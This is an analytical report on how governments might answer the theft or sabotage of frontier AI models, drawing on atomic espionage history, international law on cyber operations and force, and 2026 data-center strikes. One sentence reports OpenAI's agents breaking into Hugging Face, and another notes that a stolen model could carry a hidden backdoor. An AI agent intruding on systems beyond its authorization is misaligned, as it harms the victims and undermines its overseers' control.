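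The objection is stronger on timing, because engineers need years to turn stolen drawings into an aircraft, whereas a thief with enough chips could use a stolen model within days. If China used a stolen model in a damaging cyberattack, Washington would be responding to the damage as well as the theft, so its past restraint over espionage would be a poor guide to its response. Fear of such an attack could also push officials to act sooner and against larger targets, such as a leading Chinese AI company.

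The US government has shown that it values AI highly, mostly by restricting what China can buy. It has limited exports of advanced chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it increased the pressure on Chinese AI developers again, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Because it has already used so much of this pressure, it has less left to threaten after a theft.

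The record is therefore a better guide to Washington's minimum response than to its maximum. None of these thefts threatened to end an American lead overnight. China had been a nuclear power for 35 years when the warhead findings became public, so the stolen designs improved an arsenal it already had. People who make this objection fear a theft more like the Soviet theft of atomic secrets in the 1940s, which helped end an American monopoly.

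## How did states respond when the Soviet Union stole atomic secrets?

The United States and Britain responded to the theft of atomic secrets by prosecuting the spies they could catch, screening their own scientists more strictly, and restricting what they shared, but neither seriously punished the Soviet Union itself. The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, provoked a much stronger reaction. Five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and within a year an Air Force general and the secretary of the navy had argued in public for starting a war.

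### What the spies passed on

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, had British and Canadian partners. Its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford made the two possible bomb fuels, enriched uranium and plutonium, and its laboratory at Los Alamos designed the weapons. The plutonium bomb was the harder design. It works by implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a nuclear chain reaction starts.

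Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, did the most damage. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that he had access to all the weapons work at Los Alamos and to the method Oak Ridge was still using to enrich uranium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said Fuchs also told Moscow that plutonium tends to split spontaneously. This was entirely new to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to study.

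Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviets data on implosion from late 1944, which let them check one source against the other. Julius Rosenberg's ring mostly passed on other military technology. Its source on the bomb was David Greenglass, an Army machinist and the brother of Rosenberg's wife, Ethel.

| Spy | What the spy gave Moscow | When investigators identified the spy | Penalty |
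|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Nunn May, British physicist | Uranium samples and a report on the project | 1945 | 10 years in prison |
| Klaus Fuchs | Bomb design, uranium enrichment, early hydrogen bomb ideas | August 1949 | 14 years; served nine |
| Theodore Hall | Implosion data | 1949 or 1950 | None |
| David Greenglass | Sketches of the bomb and its explosive lenses | 1950 | 15 years |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | Greenglass's material, and other military secrets | 1950 | Execution, 1953 |
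| Oscar Seborer, Army technician | Probably details of the bomb's firing circuits | 1955 | None; he had moved to the Soviet Union |

A defector exposed May, and American codebreakers working on a project later called Venona identified Fuchs and Hall from wartime Soviet cables. A memo by AFSA (1950), the codebreakers' agency, stated that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring, but Hall was still free. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* recounts that FBI agents questioned him in March 1951, got no confession and soon gave up. The public learned about him only in 1995. Historians usually say he wasn't prosecuted because prosecutors had no evidence besides the decoded cables and didn't want to reveal the codebreaking. The Nation's article suggests that the Air Force protected him because his brother designed its missile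 engines, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

Seborer stayed hidden even longer. Historians confirmed his spying only in 2019, more than 70 years after he left Los Alamos (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*).

### How much time the theft saved

The Joint Committee estimated in 1951 that the spies had saved the Soviet program at least 18 months. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, said they had saved it one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, put the combined gain from Hall and Fuchs at two to five years.

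Soviet scientists had reason to play down the spies' help, and the American committee knew little about the Soviet program. Holloway, who had access to the scientists and some of their records, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. In September 1951 it successfully tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American one. This makes a much longer delay unlikely, although the designers had by then learned from making the copy.

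The theft saved so little time because the Soviet program lacked materials more than designs. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the program, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. The test came almost four years later. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Problems also shut the first plutonium reactor for a year.

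Soviet leaders also wasted some of what they received. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. German troops were advancing on the city and Beria suspected a trap, so nobody acted on it. Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima. Even then, most Soviet scientists could not be told where the information came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the program's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and his colleagues then did the work themselves.

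The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied the American design. A book review in a CIA journal calls the test the direct result of Soviet spying, but that understates the role of the physicists and the industry that could turn the design into a weapon.

### Prosecutions, vetting and a strained alliance

Courts punished the spies very unevenly. British investigators could not use the decoded cables against Fuchs in public, and according to an MI5 file summary at The National Archives, his conviction rested solely on his confession. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* explains that he avoided a possible death sentence because the Soviet Union had been an ally.

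Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and through Gold to Greenglass and the Rosenbergs. Gold was sentenced to 30 years in prison. The judge told the Rosenbergs that their crime was "worse than murder" and blamed them for the Korean War. Yet the Joint Committee judged Greenglass the least useful of the four atomic spies it studied, and he later admitted lying about the role of his sister, Ethel Rosenberg. Hall, who had given Moscow much better information than Greenglass had, went on to a career at Cambridge. Anatoli Yakovlev, the Soviet vice consul who had supervised Gold, left the country in 1946 and never faced trial.

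The thefts exposed obvious gaps in security. The U.S. Army had accepted without checking Britain's assurance that Fuchs was loyal, although British officials had known since 1941 that the Gestapo listed him as a Communist. In 1947 the FBI took over background checks for the American program. Britain introduced "positive vetting", which meant investigating people in sensitive posts instead of just checking their names against security files.

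Nuclear cooperation between the allies suffered too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information even with Britain. Many in Congress already wanted to protect the American monopoly, and the Canadian spy scandal that exposed May early that year strengthened their case. When British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, the United States, Britain and Canada suspended their talks on atomic cooperation. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, argues that the case did not derail the wider alliance. Still, close cooperation on nuclear weapons resumed only in 1958, so the consequences of the thefts were arguably worse for Britain than for the Soviet Union.

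### What the Soviet test caused

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, two days before Fuchs's arrest. According to *America’s Cold Warrior*, he also ordered a review of American strategy, because the Soviets could probably build atomic bombs and might later be able to build hydrogen bombs. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) links both orders to the Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China. The test also convinced Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington that the country had to spend more on defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*.

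Espionage probably sped up the hydrogen bomb program without starting it. Fuchs had attended early discussions of the weapon, and after his arrest some defense officials feared that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. In March, Truman approved preparations to produce the bomb in quantity. The theft also contributed indirectly by bringing forward the Soviet atomic test that prompted the initial decision to develop the weapon.

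The American decision quickly led to a Soviet one. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists had recommended building a hydrogen bomb, but Beria had done nothing. After Truman's announcement, Holloway said, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

### The debate over preventive war

Until August 1949, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking atomic retaliation. Some Americans wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. The mathematician John von Neumann argued for an early attack, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell favored threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy.

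*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea of preventive war through the American armed forces. In a classified 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson argued in a 1947 report on the air war against Japan that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States. By that reasoning, an American first strike would be self-defense. In December 1947, a board studying the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider the recommendation and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

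In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson soon recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Time's *War Now?* (1950) stated the argument that American nuclear superiority would never be greater, so the United States should not wait for the Soviet Union to build a couple of hundred bombs.

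Officials doubted that a preventive attack would work, and Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." An American study of May 1949 had found that atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but might unite its people behind the war. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy review that Truman had ordered, predicted in April 1950 that Soviet forces would survive an atomic attack and could still overrun most or all of Eurasia. It also warned that a surprise attack would repel many Americans, alienate allies, and do little to help the United States win the ideological conflict.

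NSC 68 rejected preventive war but allowed preemption, meaning a first strike if a Soviet blow was "on its way or about to be delivered".

President Eisenhower inherited the debate over preventive war as both countries were developing hydrogen bombs. In September 1953 he wondered privately whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. The following year he rejected a military study group's suggestion to deliberately provoke one. A draft policy by the National Security Council (1954) acknowledged that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It ruled out military action for that purpose as unacceptable to the United States and its main allies. In January 1955 Eisenhower approved the final version, which rejected preventive war.

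Hall hoped that a Soviet bomb would deter an American nuclear attack, and The Nation argues that it thwarted American plans for one. But those plans were never official policy, and the Pentagon already doubted it could win before the Soviet test. The Soviet bomb may have reinforced American restraint, but there's little evidence that it was the main cause.

### Did anyone propose force as punishment for the theft?

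The theft of atomic secrets apparently did not motivate the prominent advocates of preventive war. They wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building an arsenal, and would have made the same argument without the theft. Anderson and Matthews spoke out six months after Fuchs's conviction, but they based their case on Soviet power and intentions rather than on espionage.

The United States had some warning of the theft while it was still the only country with the bomb. The Canadian spy case became public in February 1946. A year later, Bernard Baruch, who had led American negotiations on atomic energy, reportedly told Congress that the Soviets had obtained bomb secrets, citing questions from their diplomats that seemed to depend on inside knowledge. The United States tightened security and did not retaliate with force, but it did not yet know how much Fuchs had given away. Investigators identified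 him in the same month as the Soviet test. By then, an attack could no longer have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took nuclear technology from a civilian program. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, he spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating documents about a German centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and soon took charge of an enrichment program there.

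The Dutch had become suspicious before Khan left, and his employer had moved him to less sensitive work. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so it could watch him. If so, two governments let a suspected thief continue because they valued the intelligence more than an arrest. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain more secrets by letter. An appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

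The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 under a law against importing enrichment technology without international safeguards. The penalty was therefore for building the enrichment plant, not for stealing the designs. The New York Times reported that year that officials had also discussed sabotaging the plant, which the State Department denied. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress waived the law to allow a $3.2 billion aid package. The United States stopped most aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

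Pakistan could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Stuxnet later damaged Iranian centrifuges derived from designs he had taken. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan himself in 2009, more than 33 years after he left the Netherlands.

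### How stolen weights would differ

A government could easily discover a theft of model weights as late as it discovered Fuchs's spying. Defectors and codebreakers exposed the most important atomic spies, whom laboratory security had missed. Intelligence about the thief may likewise reveal a weight theft before the developer's monitoring does. The government might then be as reluctant to disclose its source as it apparently was in Hall's case.

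The Soviet Union also resembled China today in having strong scientists of its own, so the theft saved it time on a project it could have completed anyway. But it still needed almost four years to turn a stolen design into a bomb, and Khan's team needed roughly a decade. A thief could be running copied weights within days, so the victim's government would have very little time to respond.

Restricting materials would also delay the use of stolen model weights less than it delayed the Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union then found large uranium deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. American limits on chip exports resemble the effort to control uranium, but a bomb program needed tons of uranium, while a few dozen chips can run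 a stolen model on a small scale.

Weights are also easier to steal than bomb designs were. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people on the wartime project could have given Moscow sweeping information, since a useful spy needed scientific training as well as access. Greenglass had access but little training, and when his courier offered to visit him again, a Soviet officer decided it wasn't worth the trip. An equally untrained technician who could copy a complete weights file would be as valuable as Fuchs, because the file works whether or not the thief understands it. The buyer can also test the model within hours, whereas Beria spent years worrying that his spies' reports were false. Testing might still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

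The atomic thefts are a closer precedent for stolen research secrets than for stolen model weights. The United States built three uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, each using a different process, before it learned which process was best. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviets, had worked on the best one, so he could spare them some of the expense of trying the others. A spy who told a rival AI developer which training methods had failed would save it money in the same way.

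## What does international law allow in reply to AI theft or sabotage?

If one state steals another's frontier model, international law lets the victim respond with sanctions, expulsions and export controls, but not with force. A missile strike on a data center would almost certainly entitle the victim to use force in self-defense. The law is least settled on attacks that ruin months of training without causing physical damage, and these may be the most useful way to hold back a rival's AI project.

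The UN Charter of 1945 sets the basic rules on force but predates computer networks, so lawyers apply it to hacking by analogy. The best-known attempt is the non-binding Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which independent experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Many governments have since published their own positions. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, counted 36 by the end of 2025.

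### The thresholds and the replies they permit

The table follows the distinctions in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), which sets out the shared position of all 27 member states.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | Harmful conduct that breaks no international obligation | Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats or cutting trade |
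| Breach of sovereignty or non-intervention | Infringing a state's territory or government functions, or coercing it on matters it may decide for itself | Retorsion, and countermeasures short of force |
| Use of force | Scale and effects comparable to those of conventional weapons | The same; in most states' view, still no force in reply |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defense |

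Retorsion is the easiest reply to justify legally because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone broke international law. Trade blacklisting generally counts as retorsion. A restriction that violated a trade treaty would need a further justification, such as the treaty's national security exception.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disrupting another state's computers. A state may use them only to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm, and they must be proportionate and reversible. If the theft of a model were unlawful, the victim could perhaps shut down the servers running the stolen copy, but it could not burn out their chips. Countermeasures must also end when the violation does, but a state whose weights were stolen may never know when that is, because the thief can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

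Countermeasures must also target the state responsible for the attack. A state answers for its own agencies and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its control, but normally not for a company acting alone. No government told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the victim had been a Chinese developer, China could not lawfully have taken countermeasures against the United States for the break-in itself. It might have complained that the United States knowingly let attackers use its territory. The EU holds that states have a legal duty to prevent such use, but Britain and the United States do not accept that this duty yet binds states in cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*.

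Governments don't have to publish their evidence before accusing anyone, but a government that used force and ended up in court would need a great deal of it. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, considered American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. One of the attacks followed the mining of a US warship. The United States showed that mines found nearby carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones, but the court found the evidence inconclusive. Investigators of a sabotaged training run may have even weaker evidence.

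Allies can always join in retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, so Japan or the Netherlands could restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to a state that stole model weights. It is disputed whether allies could also take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, on the victim's behalf. Delerue, a scholar of cyber law, found only six states that clearly support some form of this: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Several supporters limit it to breaches of obligations owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on genocide, and theft from an AI company would not qualify.

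### Copying the weights

Spying does not generally count as a use of force because it leaves people and property intact. Nearly every government that can spy does so, and governments have usually responded by prosecuting spies or expelling diplomats. The Tallinn Manual's Rule 32, which The Cipher Brief quotes, holds that "peacetime cyber espionage by States does not per se violate international law", although the method used might. For example, an intruder who crashed a developer's servers while copying its weights could violate international law by causing the crash.

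States disagree about whether the copying itself is unlawful. Just Security lists Canada, New Zealand and the United States among those that have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage. Austria, by contrast, said in its 2024 position that even industrial cyber espionage against companies may violate a state's sovereignty. The African Union goes further and declares unlawful "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on foreign territory, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024).

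A victim's options therefore depend partly on its stated view of the law. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an Austrian company's model, Austria could claim a breach and take countermeasures. The United States would have trouble doing the same for an American model, because on its own account the thief might have broken no international rule. China's published position says that no state should engage in cyber espionage, including "theft of important data", so if Chinese spies stole a model, the victim could cite that position against China. The 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi on cyber theft was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

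### Would a sufficiently dangerous model be an exception?

A government could argue that some models are too dangerous for the ordinary rule, because a victim that waits until the thief uses one may be too late to prevent the harm. The EU declaration offers some support for this argument, since it includes indirect deaths and damage in the test for whether a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack.

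That support is weak, because the thief's government would still have to decide to attack someone after the theft, and the victim could respond to that attack separately. The Tallinn Manual lists the immediacy and directness of harm among the factors states are likely to weigh when judging whether an operation is a use of force, and copying a file causes little immediate or direct harm.

Another problem with this argument is that a hacking model is just as dangerous when a rival trains it from scratch. If the danger justifies force after a theft, it should also justify force against any rival that builds such a model. That conclusion conflicts with how international law treats weapons. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting a state's armaments except those the state had accepted. Governments have also stolen nuclear warhead designs,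 and the victims did not claim a right to respond with force.

A more defensible change would be to treat the theft of frontier weights as a breach of sovereignty, which would permit countermeasures but not force. But the same rule would apply to the victim's own spies. Lawfare observes that states that designate model weights as national security assets gain an interest in legal protection they have historically resisted. The United States would have to decide whether protecting its developers was worth calling some of its own intelligence operations unlawful. It could try to limit the rule to frontier models, but China would probably ask for a similar exception for whatever it most wanted to protect.

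### Covertly degrading a training run

Tampering with a training run changes the victim's property, so the attacker can't easily defend it as ordinary spying. Most NATO members would probably call the tampering a breach of sovereignty if it caused substantial harm on the victim's territory. Britain, with some American support, treats sovereignty as a principle rather than a rule that a state can violate, so it would have to rely on the ban on intervention to call the tampering unlawful.

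Unlawful intervention requires coercion, and secret sabotage is hard to call coercive. A government that never learns why its developer's model performed poorly has not been forced into any decision. Coercion is easier to show if the saboteur demands that the victim abandon its AI program. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends on rivals knowing about the threat, which would also make coercion easier to show. If the threatened attack would be an unlawful use of force, the UN Charter prohibits the threat as well.

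Few governments are likely to call the sabotage of one training run a use of force. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it couldn't rule out treating a cyber operation with very serious economic effects as a use of force, and ComplexDiscovery reports that many NATO members would give weight to severe economic harm. A spoiled run is a heavy loss for a developer, but it does far less damage to a national economy than a bombing campaign does.

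The underlying disagreement is about whether lost function or corrupted data counts as damage. Biggio and Kastelic studied how states answer this in the law of war, where "attack" means an act of violence that triggers the rules protecting civilians. This test differs from the Charter's threshold for self-defense, but it shows how governments think about damage. Of the 24 states that mention "attack", six require physical harm or something close to it, 12 accept less, and six have not settled the matter. Israel takes the narrower view, while Germany and Japan take the broader one. Only 11 states address whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage. Seven say it is, two say it isn't, and two want further study.

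Two warring parties could therefore disagree about whether corrupting a weights file is an attack. On the narrow view, it would not be, and the attacker would owe civilians only a general duty of care and any special protections that applied. On the broad view, it would be, and the attacker would have to show that the model was a military target and that the expected civilian losses were not excessive.

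A state that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's training run may plant malicious code long before using it. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether planting code that has no other effect violates sovereignty. Austria holds that the law of countermeasures cannot justify planting "logic bombs" in advance, since the other state has not yet done anything wrong.

### Destroying chips, or bombing the building

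The law is clearer once a cyberattack physically destroys equipment. Under the Tallinn Manual's approach, an operation that does significant physical damage is a use of force, whatever tool the attacker used. An attack on cooling equipment might not do that much damage, because chips normally slow down or shut off before they overheat. The victim would then lose several hours of work, but not the chips unless those safeguards failed. Even states that take the narrow view of damage may count lost function as damage if engineers have to replace physical parts, so an attacker may not know beforehand which rules its operation will break.

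Some, but not all, of the Tallinn experts thought Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack. A cyberattack that destroyed thousands of AI chips would cause much more financial damage than Stuxnet did but might injure nobody, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether it was an armed attack.

The United States would have less difficulty justifying self-defense, because it recognizes no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, any unlawful use of force permits self-defense, subject to necessity and proportionality. The same rule would cover an American operation that burned out chips in a Chinese data center, so China could cite the American position to justify a military response.

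A missile strike on a data center would clearly be a use of force and, unless the damage was trivial, an armed attack. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombarding another state's territory as an act of aggression. The state hosting the data center would have the right of self-defense, and allies could join only if that state asked them to.

States may use force in self-defense to stop an attack or prevent the next one, but not merely to punish, so a single cyberattack that is over and unlikely to recur is a weak basis for force, even if it did great damage. A government that draws a red line by promising military retaliation for destroyed chips can therefore threaten more than the law allows. To act on that threat lawfully, it would need evidence that more attacks were coming and would have to limit its response to what was needed to stop them.

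### Could a training run justify striking first?

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally. Many others accept the use of force to halt an imminent armed attack, which *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, calls anticipatory self-defense.

The standard for self-defense comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". As restated in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026), the test requires that the attack be under way or imminent, that no alternative remedy exist, and that the force be no greater than necessary.

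A training run can't meet this test merely because it might produce a powerful model. Training is preparation, and it doesn't show whether the government will attack anyone. In 1981 Israel argued that it had to destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq could build a bomb, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

Some states now interpret imminence more broadly. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors that includes the probability and likely scale of an attack, and whether there will be another chance to act. Most of the Tallinn experts would permit force when an attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the victim is about to lose its last effective chance to defend itself. Australia adopted the same standard in 2017.

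The "last opportunity" part suits AI unusually well, because one strike before training ends might destroy the only complete copy of a model, and a week later there could be copies in ten places. But the other part requires an enemy committed to attacking. Intercepted orders to use the model against a neighbor's power grid as soon as it was ready might meet that requirement, particularly if troops were also mobilizing. Evidence that the model would give its owner a decisive advantage would not be enough, even on the wider reading, without evidence of a planned attack.

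A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tries to avoid this requirement. It declares that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, cites Article 51, and states that parties won't regard qualifying "Protective Actions" as aggression. This might count as advance consent among members, since force within the limits of a state's consent doesn't breach the Charter. But a country that refuses to join would not have given that consent, and members would be most likely to attack such a country.

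The draft's precedents, the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the measures against Iraq in the 1990s, are weak support for a new right. Security Council resolutions required Iraq to disarm, but the Council never authorized the strikes on Iran. States still disagree about when they may attack Iran. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American attack of 2026 met neither exception to the ban on force, because the Council had not approved it and Iran was not attacking at the time.

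A state could also seek authorization from the Security Council or plead necessity. The Council may authorize force against any threat to peace without waiting for an attack, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Necessity can't excuse aggression, so it wouldn't cover bombing. It might cover a limited cyber operation that paused a dangerous training run, but the state would have to prove that disaster was certain to follow and that nothing else, including diplomacy, could prevent it. AI researchers are far from agreeing that any training run meets those conditions.

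### When a data center is a lawful target in war

Once a war begins, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, written after Iran struck commercial sites in the Gulf in March 2026, applies this test to AI. A data center would qualify if it is running or updating a targeting system for an army in the current war, but not merely because it trained the system before the war. The owner's contract with the armed forces is not enough either, because the particular building must serve them or be almost certain to do so later.

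A training run for a general-purpose frontier model is a harder case. If the armed forces have definite plans to use the finished model in the war, the training site may be a lawful target. If they're only one of many likely customers, the military advantage of destroying the site is speculative. The United States has long claimed a wider right to attack economic activity that sustains an enemy's war effort, a view that many other states reject. An enemy that adopted the American view could more easily justify attacking American AI companies, which earn large revenues and supply much of the economy.

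Most states presume that an object is civilian when its use is in doubt. Under this presumption, an attacker may not bomb a data center just because it might have a military use.

Many commercial data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a military objective, but governments disagree about the civilian equipment inside. Suppose that 50 of a building's 1,000 servers handle military work. If an attacker can't hit one part of the building without damaging the rest, the United States and Israel hold that it need not count the other 950 servers when judging whether civilian losses would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that the attacker must count them. The attacker would also have to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the 50 military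 servers, if one was feasible.

Both views require an attacker to count foreseeable deaths and physical damage outside the building, including deaths caused by hospital system failures. Customers' loss of access to their bank accounts for a day doesn't count. The attacker must weigh the harm against the military advantage, which is small if the site is one of several that hold the same military data. Scarce AI chips may be harder to replace than data, so a strike on a large training or computing site could offer a greater advantage.

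Data center staff remain civilians. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes in *Clouds of war* that they may lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities. Routine maintenance would not normally count as direct participation, but helping to run a particular military operation might.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets. Current law doesn't rule them out as targets, but it does require governments to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attacks. A legal expert quoted by The Intercept (2026) warned that putting military AI on commercial cloud systems could raise legal concerns if it made a strike more likely. Armed forces can reduce the danger by using separate buildings, as South Korea does for sensitive defense documents, or portable data centers of the kind Amazon makes for the Pentagon. Separation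 costs more, and armed forces that choose it may not get the most advanced chips.

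## What happened when data centers were attacked in war?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck commercial data centers in 2026. All three were already at war and mostly treated data centers as additional targets alongside power plants, factories and company offices. Ukraine is the only victim that clearly retaliated by striking the attacker's data centers, and Russia kept striking Ukrainian data centers afterwards.

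### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, in the first days of the war that began with an American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI. But Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work.

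The three sites went offline, interrupting banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the fire suppression systems had done further damage. In September the company concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that were stored only at two of the facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had restarted elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still reach.

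The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has shown publicly that it used these three sites. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it had, and suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. After the strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Because the list includes offices, it looks more like part of a campaign against American business than an attempt to slow American AI.

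Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of the conflict area. The United States does not appear to have responded to the data center strikes separately from the rest of Iran's attacks. RUSI notes that American and Israeli forces also attacked Iranian digital infrastructure, both physically and through cyberattacks, but does not describe this as a response to the strikes on Amazon. In October, Iran's security chief again threatened to attack data centers if fighting resumed.

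RUSI says March 1 was the first time physical force was used against public cloud infrastructure. But Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its invasion, so it is doubtful that March 1 was the first deliberate bombing of any data center in war.

### Russia and Ukraine exchange strikes

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September 2026, and Ukraine responded about two weeks later.

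| Date | Attacker | Site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Russia | Kyiv site used by the internet provider UTELS | Outages for about 100,000 households |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown that interrupted several TV channels |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete halt |
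| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Loss of several modules |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete halt |
| October 14 | Russia | Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | A hit, according to Russia's defense ministry |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to an unfinished building |
| By October 18 | Ukraine | VK, a social media company | A hit; extent of damage unclear |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Destruction beyond repair |

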